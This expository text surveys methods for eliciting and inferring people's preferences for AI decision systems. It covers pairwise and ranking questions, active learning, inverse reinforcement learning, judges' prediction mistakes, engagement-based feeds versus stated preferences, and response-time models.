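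In a best-worst question, the doctor picks the best and worst of a small group, which gives a partial ranking. With four patients, the two picks settle the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. Designers usually model the "worst" pick with the same formula as the "best" pick but reverse the signs of the utilities. This assumes the doctor uses the same weights for both picks. If she picks the best patient based on years gained and the worst based on a criminal record, no single set of weights will fit her answers well.

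In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tested whether rankings find a person's preferred option faster than pairwise comparisons. Their system added one new option with each question. In the pairwise version, the person compared the new option with the winner of the previous comparison. In the ranking version, the person inserted it into a growing ranked list. In the clustering version, the person sorted the options into a single best option, a good group and a bad group. With simulated users, ranking generally worked best, and pairwise comparison was worse than every alternative.

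The advantage disappeared with real people. The researchers asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Participants followed a description of someone else's preferences, so the researchers could calculate how good each choice was. They had one minute per format, and all three formats led to similarly good jobs. In the simulations, the researchers had compared formats by the number of questions, but inserting an option into a list takes longer than choosing between two. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in a minute, but only 8 to 10 in the other formats.

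Participants most often chose ranking as the format they would want in a decision tool, even though slightly more of them found it too much effort. Clustering was the least popular. Because participants were playing a role, the experiment measures how well each format conveys a known preference and cannot show how well it uncovers a person's own preferences.

A smaller trial in Amsterdam used real preferences. Two traffic experts from the city looked for the best signal setting for a busy area among 75 candidates, using 11 measures of delay and queue length. They stopped when satisfied, after 22 and 20 pairwise questions but only 8 and 12 ranking questions. Both preferred ranking. They chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise questions, so for at least one expert the "best" setting depended on the format.

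### Gambles and strength of preference

None of the choices between certain results shows how much risk a person would accept to get a better one. A gamble does. In the loan example, it can show where refusal lies between default and repayment. A designer can ask whether the lender would rather refuse or make a loan with a 60 per cent chance of repayment, then vary the chance until the lender is indifferent. If that happens at 85 per cent, and repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the value of refusing is

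0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

This is the latent value that the lender's rating of 0.5 did not capture. If each answer halves the remaining range, five questions are enough to find the value to within about 0.03. For ten patients, the best and worst are the ends of the scale, so valuing the other eight takes about 40 questions.

Gambles measure the kind of value used in an expected-reward formula, including the person's dislike of risk. But the result is accurate only if people understand the probabilities. If the lender treats an 85 per cent chance as 75 per cent, the recorded value of refusing is 0.85 but the true value is 0.75.

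A designer could also ask, "By how much do you prefer A to B?" Zintgraf and colleagues decided against this because people's preferences naturally form an order and the model might infer too much from the numbers.

### Choosing the next question

Because people tire, designers often let a computer pick each question in light of the earlier answers. This is called active learning. A common rule picks the question with the highest expected information, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, express as

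information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A 50–50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 answer has 0.47, and an answer that is certain has 0. The formula favours questions whose answers the system cannot predict but could if it knew the person's preferences.

Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about a doctor: she cares mostly about years gained, or she cares mostly about waiting time. It can ask her one of three questions.

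| Question | Chance of A if years gained matter most | Chance of A if waiting time matters most | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy under the hypotheses | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are almost identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A gains many more years, B has waited much longer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A gains many more years, B has waited slightly longer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

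The system asks about the patients who differ greatly on both attributes. If the doctor chooses A, the probability that she cares mostly about years gained rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A similar question would now provide only 0.21 bits, because the system can already predict her likely answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a system using this rule should stop once no question provides enough information to justify asking it. If the designers decide that a question must provide at least 0.25 bits to justify the doctor's time, the system should stop here unless it has a better question.

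A system that looks only for unpredictable answers would rate the near-identical pair just as highly. Bıyık and colleagues found this flaw in volume removal, a popular method for choosing which questions a robot asks. A robot using it could ask whether a person wants it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Even two identical options would count as a perfect question. In experiments with simulated and real users, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that systems learned faster with the information rule than with volume removal.

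Information about preferences does not always help with the decision. Goldberger and Rudi describe a mistake they made when combining ratings with comparisons. Ratings reveal the average quality of all the options, which reduces uncertainty about each one but does not help to find the best. A rule that rewards any reduction in uncertainty therefore leads to too many requests for ratings. The opposite mistake is to value a question only if its answer could change the current selection, since some answers are useful mainly because they show what to ask next.

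### Adaptive questions about COVID-19 patients

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that optimises the recommendation directly. The method keeps every set of attribute weights that fits a person's answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency, and recommends the option with the highest worst-case utility across those weights. It then asks the question that would most raise this worst-case utility if the person gave the least helpful answer.

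The options were 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get scarce critical-care beds. The researchers generated the policies at random from rules about age and waiting time, and simulated their results with British data from spring and summer 2020. For each policy, participants saw the number of life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. Half of the participants answered 10 adaptive questions and then 10 random ones, and the other half answered the random ones first. The system made one recommendation from each set of answers, and participants then chose between the two.

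Of the 193 people in the analysis, 94 preferred the recommendation based on the adaptive questions, 61 preferred the other recommendation, and 38 were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions had led to the same policy. The paper reports a 21 per cent advantage for the adaptive questions, which is the 33-person difference divided by the 155 people who had a preference. It does not mean that the policies were 21 per cent better.

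This is good evidence that adaptive questions can work with real people, not just in simulations, but weaker evidence about hospital policy. The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare, and they spent an average of 6.5 minutes on the whole survey. The final test used the same kind of pairwise comparison, so it could not reveal an elicitation gap caused by the format. Each person compared only two recommendations, so either could have been far from that person's favourite among the 25.

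### When adaptive questions fail

An adaptive method chooses the next question based on what it has inferred from earlier answers, so it can waste questions if those inferences are wrong. Keswani and colleagues studied this by comparing two adaptive methods with random questions, using simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. They measured how well the fitted model predicted 1,000 further choices.

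In one set of simulations, people changed their preferences partway through. Some began to use only one attribute, as a tired respondent might, while others switched to entirely new weights. With five attributes, the better adaptive method recovered and overtook random questions within 20 questions of the change on average, even when the weights changed completely. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods, which had chosen their earlier questions to refine the old preferences, often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse.

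Adaptive questions also lost most of their advantage when the model of people's reasoning was badly wrong. Keswani and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to people who used if-then rules, who gave an attribute more weight when it appeared with another, or who relied on attributes missing from the survey. The further people's reasoning was from a weighted sum, the less the adaptive methods gained over random questions. With if-then rules and few attributes, the adaptive methods tended to do the same as random questions or worse. A question can be highly informative about which weighted sum fits best without revealing anything about a rule that no weighted sum can express.

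The better adaptive method still beat random questions, even with a lot of noise, when people had fixed weights and made random errors in comparing patients, but it had almost no advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. Real respondents may resemble the second case, because in the kidney survey that Keswani and colleagues draw on, many people's estimated weights differed markedly between sessions on different days.

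The simulations cannot show how often real surveys run into these problems, and some of the remedies require knowing in advance which problem to expect. If early answers are likely to be unstable, designers can start with practice questions and discard the answers, or give recent answers more weight. If attributes may interact, designers can include interactions in the model from the start. They can also mix random questions in with the adaptive ones, so that they still have useful answers if they later find that they picked the wrong model. Answers to adaptive questions are hard to reuse with a different model because the old model determined which questions were asked.

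## Inferring preferences from behaviour and past decisions

Designers can also infer preferences from records of what people have already done, such as court rulings, hospital treatments, and the clicks and time spent on each page of a website. These records are plentiful, and collecting them doesn't require a survey. The choices also had real stakes, since a judge who releases a defendant has to live with the result, unlike a survey respondent who makes the same choice.

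Records can also help when nobody knows how to write a goal down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks with no obvious formula for success. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

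Copying people's past choices is simpler than inferring their preferences, but it gives little guidance when circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so its records show little about what people would buy under a low tax. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated their choices under other tax rates. An AI decision system faces a similar task whenever it scores an action that nobody took.

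### From a record of choices to a reward

Dynamic discrete choice estimation, from economics, and inverse reinforcement learning, from computer science, are both used to infer preferences from recorded choices. In both methods, researchers assume a rule for how people choose, then look for the reward that makes those choices most probable. Inverse reinforcement learning is so named because it reverses the usual task of finding the best behaviour for a known reward.

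The usual rule assumes that people look ahead, so that the total value of action a in context x is

U(x, a) = r(x, a) + β · Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′)

Here r is the immediate reward, P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in situation x leads to situation x′, V(x′) is the value of that new situation, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The rule also assumes that people choose with some noise. If the noise is Gumbel, the probability of each action follows the same formula as the first choice in a Plackett-Luce ranking, with U as the utility. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

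Suppose a surgeon has to decide whether a patient should accept an imperfect kidney or spend another year on dialysis and take whatever kidney comes next. The designer assumes that an imperfect kidney is worth 5 and a good one 8, in units of noise, that β is 0.9, and that the surgeon expects next year's kidney to be good with a probability of 0.5. The unknown is d, the value of a year on dialysis. Accepting is worth 5, and waiting is worth

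d + 0.9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) = d + 5.85

The surgeon accepted the kidney in 75 of 100 such cases. The software tries different values of d and calculates how probable each makes this record. If d is −0.85, the two options are equally good, and every recorded choice has a probability of 0.5. If d is −1.95, the model predicts acceptance 75 per cent of the time, which makes the record nearly half a million times more probable than at −0.85. No other value makes the record more probable, so the estimate is −1.95. Real applications follow the same principle, but they have many contexts and unknown rewards, and the software must compute or approximate the best forward-looking behaviour for each candidate reward.

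The estimate depends on numbers that the record does not contain. If the surgeon thought the chance of a good kidney was only 0.1, the same 75 acceptances would imply that d is −0.87. If the chance is 0.5 again but an imperfect kidney is worth 4 instead of 5, d is −2.50. This last model fits the record exactly as well as the original, but their predictions differ once circumstances change. If the chance of a good kidney rises to 0.9, the original model predicts that the surgeon will accept an imperfect kidney 50 per cent of the time, and the last model predicts 42 per cent.

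Rawat and Rust explain that economists often infer preferences from behaviour by fixing the value of one action in each situation and assuming that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If the fixed value is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict behaviour wrongly under a new policy, although some predictions do not depend on that value. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can narrow the range of preferences that could explain their behaviour.

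The two fields also interpret the noise differently. Economists treat it as considerations known to the person but not to the observer, in which case all 25 of the surgeon's refusals may have been right. Much of inverse reinforcement learning treats it as randomness in behaviour. The formula is the same, so the fit cannot show whether an unusual choice was a slip or had a good reason.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

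These methods assume that people pursue their goals at least fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

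For any planner p, one can define an opposite planner, −p, that does with each reward what p would do with its negative. Applying the opposite planner to the opposite reward gives

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Every possible reward fits a person's observed behaviour if the observer may assume any planner, meaning any way of turning rewards into actions. For example, a surgeon who wants patients to live and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants them to die and reliably picks the worst way to bring this about. The same behaviour could also come from a surgeon who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or from one who values only performing the actions on record.

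More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Acting cautiously does not guarantee low regret either, because whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that choosing the simplest one is not enough to infer preferences from behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanation that the surgeon is benevolent and the explanation that the surgeon is murderous are about equally simple. The explanation that the surgeon values exactly the recorded actions is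 close to the simplest possible, since any program that describes a planner and a reward must contain enough information to generate the behaviour.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the reversed and trivial explanations for any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the realistic one is more complex.

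### What assumptions about error can add

People constantly attribute goals to one another, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A designer can use such assumptions too. For example, assuming that surgeons usually choose treatments that serve their aims is enough to rule out the hypothesis that they aim to kill their patients.

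Methods that infer preferences from behaviour can correct for particular errors by including them in their assumptions about how people decide. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presents a model of people who may have false beliefs and may give in to immediate rewards against their own plans. The model estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements around a simple grid. When a few actions fit several explanations, as they often do, the model gives a probability for each.

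Knowing a person's goal makes it easier to identify their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game and then estimated the server's beliefs about each direction of serve. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, likewise use behaviour to infer what people believe about how the world responds to their actions.

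The behavioural record cannot fully test these assumptions. If someone pays for a gym and never goes, a model that allows only random error will imply that they do not want to exercise, while a model that allows for weak self-control may imply that they do. Both models fit the record, and choosing between them partly means deciding whether the reward R represents the person's stable behaviour or their considered wishes. A wrong assumption also does not show up as uncertainty, and more data can make a badly specified model assign a higher probability to the wrong reward.

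### Mistaken beliefs

A false belief about what will happen can look like a preference. Suppose a judge cares about only two errors: releasing a defendant who then misses court, and detaining one who would have appeared. If the chance of missing court is p, detention is the better choice when

p × (cost of a missed hearing) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless detention)

If the judge detains defendants whose true risk of missing a hearing is at least 25 per cent, a designer who assumes the judge estimates risk accurately will conclude that the judge considers a missed hearing three times as bad as a needless detention. But if the judge mistakes a 25 per cent risk for a 50 per cent risk, the judge actually considers the two errors equally bad. A system that combines the threefold weight with accurate predictions will then detain people whom the judge would release if aware of their true risk.

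Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examines when court records can reveal judges' prediction mistakes. He proves that they cannot if every characteristic of a defendant may affect what the judge wants, because an odd decision can then always reflect an odd preference. The same is true if nothing limits how detained defendants might have behaved had they been released, because the decision can then always reflect something the judge learned in the courtroom.

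He therefore assumes that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, affect the judge's preferences, while the rest, such as previous missed hearings, affect only the judge's predictions. He also assumes that New York City assigns judges to cases almost at random within each court and shift. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the behaviour of people whom lenient judges release puts an upper limit on how badly those detained by a strict judge could have behaved.

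Under these assumptions, some pairs of decisions have no justification. Suppose 40 per cent of one group of released defendants missed court, while at most 25 per cent of a detained group of the same race and age would have. The judge could have done better by detaining more of the first group and releasing more of the second, however the judge weighs the two errors.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who together heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. At least 20 per cent of these judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court (Rambachan, 2024). They treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike in risk than those defendants were.

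This is strong evidence that decision records contain errors of belief as well as preferences, but it depends on the first assumption. A judge who thinks that people with long records deserve detention regardless of risk could fail the test without making any prediction errors. Rambachan reduced this concern by trying several lists of characteristics that might affect preferences, including race and age together, and race and charge severity together.

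Designers who correct the judges' predictions still need to know how much weight to give missed hearings relative to detention. Rambachan estimates that an algorithm replacing these judges only in the safest and riskiest cases would do at least as well as they did, with gains of up to 20 per cent in the worst case. Replacing them in every case could make outcomes up to 25 per cent worse, depending on that weight. The judges' mistakes make the weight harder to infer from their rulings.

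### Missing options and missing aims

A choice shows only what a person preferred among the options available, and records often list the result but not the alternatives. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) notes that in US courts, a defendant may stay in jail because they cannot pay the bail a judge set. A dataset that records this defendant as "detained" does not show whether the judge wanted detention or expected the defendant to pay. When Rambachan extended his test for systematic mistakes to include judges' predictions about who could pay, the share of judges who made such mistakes rose to at least 32 per cent.

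A model that ignores which options were available can infer the reverse of the real preference. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases, and a supervision programme has a place for the defendant in only 50 of them. The judge chooses supervision in 45 of those 50 cases and detains the defendant in all the others. Comparing choices only in the cases with a place gives supervision a log-odds advantage of ln(45/5) = 2.20. A model that assumes both options were always available compares 45 choices of supervision with 55 of detention, and so gives detention an advantage of ln(55/45) = 0.20. Records of who received donated lungs raise the same difficulty, because a doctor can accept only the organs on offer.

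Online platforms decide which options people see. Users cannot click on a post that never appears, and many read only the first few posts. A platform can also change the behaviour it learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender treated this behaviour as evidence of what they liked, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended.

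The record can also omit the reasons for a decision. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), US judges ordinarily consider the risks of a missed hearing and a new crime "among a variety of other concerns". If a judge releases a defendant because they have to care for a child, and the data contain only sex, age and charges, the model will attribute the decision to one of those. Survey respondents cause the same distortion when they guess a missing attribute, but here designers cannot ask the judge a follow-up question.

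In New York, women made up 19.7 per cent of the defendants released by the 25 judges Rambachan studied, compared with 10.6 per cent of those the judges detained. A reward model fitted to these rulings might favour releasing women. The difference could reflect leniency towards women, less serious charges, lower risk, or family duties that the data omit. Each explanation implies a different rule for future cases, and the record allows checks only on the charges and some measures of risk.

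New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing, but that requirement does not show which aims they acted on. Designers therefore have to ask judges about their reasons or decide for themselves which aims the system may adopt.

### Impulse and the inversion problem

People also do things they do not want to do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner cannot resist crisps, and so used to buy only a few small bags. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders larger ones. Its predictions of what the owner will eat become more accurate, but it serves the owner worse.

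Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour, and so needs a theory of how mental states produce behaviour, which more data cannot replace. They compare the designer to a submarine commander, who must know how sound travels through water to turn sonar echoes into distances.

The problem also affects records of expert decisions. A system that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses learns their errors along with their expertise. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet Kleinberg et al. know of no such system that takes fatigue into account. The datasets usually do not record how long the radiologist had been working.

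Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, put impulse into a formal model of social media. A user views posts one at a time. After each post, the user still wants more with probability c and otherwise has had enough. With probability m, however, the post triggers an impulse to view the next one regardless. Each post that the user wants is worth v, and viewing any post costs w, the value of doing something else. The user therefore views 1/(1 − c) wanted posts on average, followed by m/(1 − m) unwanted ones, and the expected value of a visit is

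(v − w)/(1 − c) − w · m/(1 − m)

The table sets v at 1.5 and w at 1.

| Version of the feed | c | m | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Total views | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More satisfying | 0.83 | 0.50 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Still more compulsive | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

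Two of the changes raise the number of views from 6 to 7, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that measures only views cannot tell them apart. In the last version, a user who foresees how the visit will go stops coming. Engagement can thus rise steadily until people suddenly quit, even if the platform's only aim is to make them happy.

Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook that fits this account. It found that the main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or, in India, another religion, even though users had said they valued these posts as much as others. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the same bias. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure appeared to make people's choices more biased, which suggests that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions.

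### An audit of engagement against stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well engagement tracks what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person. The algorithm chose tweets using predictions of behaviour such as replying, retweeting and lingering. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

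Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the tweets it chose expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

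Engagement therefore gave some evidence of what people wanted, but it was misleading about politics, where anger draws replies. The comparison feed came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the difference. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also captured each person's feed at a single moment, so it cannot show how the effect develops.

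Later research on X found a similar pattern. The algorithm promoted posts that clashed with users' values, apparently because users argued with them (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 715 Americans shared their feeds and completed a survey of their values for the study (IT之家, *斯坦福大学研究*, 2026). The same report cites X's former head of product as saying that the platform has since cut its recommendations of such posts by a factor of ten.

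Milli and colleagues also built a feed from stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each participant most wanted out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The Facebook audit, by contrast, had found that stated preferences reduced bias between groups. One possible reason for the difference is that people prefer their own political side on reflection, but rank friends by race more by reflex. The small pool of tweets could also explain the result, since about half came from the engagement algorithm and few may have been civil posts from the other side.

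### Tests of feeds based on stated preferences

Newer studies let people shape their feeds more directly. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds also contained a similar amount of news from the other political side, which counts against the worry that stated preferences must produce echo chambers.

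In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), feeds based on stated preferences improved on a baseline only when people could explain what they wanted in an interview. Of the interview group, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed, 29 per cent preferred the baseline and 23 per cent had no preference. In another group, which used structured manual controls, the split was close to even, with 33 per cent preferring the resulting feed and 28 per cent preferring the baseline.

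Re-ranking can also work on a live feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by engagement and the other by a value they had said was important to them, and said which contained more content reflecting that value. This tests whether people can recognise the value in the ranking, not whether they would rather use the feed.

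A system that learns from pooled behaviour also gives the most weight to the preferences of heavy users, who produce the most clicks and may want something different from everyone else. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46 per cent of Americans surveyed preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent algorithmic ones. Algorithmic feeds may serve heavy users better than other people, or heavy users may have grown used to these feeds.

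Even accurate stated preferences may not lead to good results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that users' perceptions of content do not always match the quality of its information. If the goal is a person's well-being, designers have to measure the effects of a feed as well as people's opinions of it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects among 9,386 users, randomly assigned to a control group or one of five alternative rankings across three platforms. Over six months around the 2024 US election, the alternative rankings reduced hostility between political camps. The trial leaves open whether ranking by users' stated preferences would have done the same.

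## Fitting a reward model to noisy answers

Fitting a reward model q to a stakeholder's ratings, comparisons and past choices requires two assumptions. One is the form of the utility function, such as a weighted sum of attributes or a neural network. The other is a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for any set of utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti present nine models that share one flexible type of utility function and differ mainly in how they explain people's answers, for example by random errors or by an inability to tell close options apart.

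### What choices leave undetermined

Suppose options A and B differ in value by d for a particular person, and k measures how consistently the person acts on such differences. The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons then becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−k · d))

The answers depend only on k · d, so they cannot determine the zero point or scale of the values, or distinguish a strong preference from consistent answering.

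When a system decides for one stakeholder, the zero point and the scale of the outcome values don't affect which action is best, so they can stay unknown. Adding 5 to the value of every outcome adds 5 to the expected reward of every action, because each action's outcome probabilities add up to 1. Doubling the values doubles all the expected rewards.

The zero point matters if a designer uses the wrong formula to convert utilities to scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a lender chooses refusal over default 99.8 per cent of the time and repayment over refusal 75 per cent of the time. If the lender is equally consistent in both comparisons, the utility gaps are ln(0.998/0.002) = 6.21 and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. With default set at 0 and repayment at 1, refusal scores 6.21/(6.21 + 1.10) = 0.85, so the system should lend when the chance of repayment exceeds 85 per cent.

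The designer might instead pass each utility u through the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which also gives numbers between 0 and 1. The system's lending threshold then depends on which outcome is given a utility of 0, even though the lender's answers are the same. The system will lend only when the chance of repayment exceeds 99.7 per cent if that outcome is default, or 67 per cent if it is refusal.

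Differences in consistency are harder to avoid. Suppose the lender was half as consistent when comparing repayment with refusal, perhaps because those questions came at the end of a long survey. The real gap is then 2.20 instead of 1.10, and refusal belongs at 0.74 instead of 0.85. The system would refuse a loan with an 80 per cent chance of repayment, which the lender would want to grant.

When choices are nearly unanimous, the estimated strength of a preference also depends heavily on a few mistaken answers. The lender mistakenly chose default over refusal twice in a thousand answers. With ten such mistakes, the estimate for refusal would have been 0.81.

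### Separating strength from caution

The time people take to answer can help, because they usually decide faster when they have a clear preference. The standard account of this in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a barrier, b for option A or −b for option B. The total changes at an average rate of d, the difference in value between the options. A cautious person has a high barrier, so they answer more slowly and more consistently.

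Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use two formulas from this model:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2b · d))

mean decision time = (b/d) × (share choosing A − share choosing B)

The first model is Bradley-Terry with k = 2b. The table applies both models to three doctors who each choose patient A over patient B 75 per cent of the time. Times are in seconds.

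| Doctor | Difference in value, d | Barrier, b | Mean decision time | Reading time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.55 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| Careful | 0.27 | 2 | 3.64 | 1.00 | 4.64 |
| Hasty but slow to read | 0.55 | 1 | 0.91 | 3.73 | 4.64 |

The hasty doctor's preference is twice as strong as the careful doctor's, but the choices alone do not show this. Decision times do. For the careful doctor, the difference between the two shares is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and dividing it by the mean decision time gives d/b = 0.5/3.64 = 0.137. The choices give 2b · d = ln 3 = 1.10. Multiplying these two results and halving the product removes b and leaves d²:

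d = √(0.137 × 1.10/2) = 0.27

The same calculation gives 0.55 for the hasty doctor.

A statistician who assumed that everyone needs one second to read would mistake the third doctor for the careful one and halve the estimated strength of preference. When Li and colleagues simulated choices for participants from three datasets, leaving reading time in the data made little difference, but they assumed that each person's reading time was constant. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that reading time may vary with the text in language tasks. It would also vary for a doctor reading patient files of different lengths.

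The model also fixes the amount of noise in the evidence. If a doctor's noise, difference in value and barrier all doubled, the doctor would make the same choices in the same times. Response times therefore separate strength of preference from caution, but not from the noise in a person's thinking. This is enough for a decision on behalf of one person if the noise stays constant from question to question, since only the relative sizes of the differences in value matter.

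Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. Suppose the lender's barrier is 1 and the rate at which the lender chooses refusal over default rises from 99.0 to 99.8 per cent. The change would be hard to detect from choices, but the mean decision time would fall by a quarter. In simulations by Li and colleagues, decision times helped a system find a person's best option more reliably within a fixed time, but added little when preferences were weak.

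### Inferring the direction of a preference

Drift-diffusion and Bradley-Terry both assume a particular kind of noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that without some assumption about the noise, choice rates do not even reveal which of two options a person prefers, meaning the one with the higher utility on average.

In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60 per cent of the time. The sure payment's advantage in utility is at most 0.83 when they choose it, while the gamble's can be as large as 2.31 when they choose that. On average the gamble's utility is higher by 0.05, so a statistician who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly infer that the person prefers the sure payment on average.

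Response times can prevent this mistake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a person answers faster when the difference in utility at that moment is larger, and that this relationship is the same whichever option has the higher utility. They prove that a person prefers A to B if, at every cut-off time, at least as many of the answers given so far are for A as for B, and A is strictly ahead at some cut-off. In the example, the fastest choices are all for the gamble, but the sure payment leads once all the answers are counted. Neither option passes the test, so the statistician draws no conclusion about which one the person prefers.

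If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that nobody has compared. Suppose a doctor chooses patient C over patient A 75 per cent of the time, and C over B 80 per cent of the time. For each comparison, the method takes the response times when the doctor chose C and finds the percentile given by (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of choices for C. This is the 33rd percentile for the comparison with A and the 25th for the comparison with B. If the response time at that percentile is longer for A than for B, C's lead over A is smaller than its lead over B, so the doctor prefers A to B.

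These results hold even if response times have extra random variation, as long as it does not systematically reverse the link between faster answers and stronger preferences. Habit could reverse that link. For example, a doctor who quickly picks the more familiar treatment by reflex, and chooses the other only after thinking, will seem to strongly prefer the familiar one.

### Response times in practice

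*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can recover response times from time stamps even in experiments designed for other purposes. The evidence that these times improve reward models still comes mostly from simulations. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the times. Their method was more accurate than one using choices alone, and it tolerated errors in the estimated decision times.

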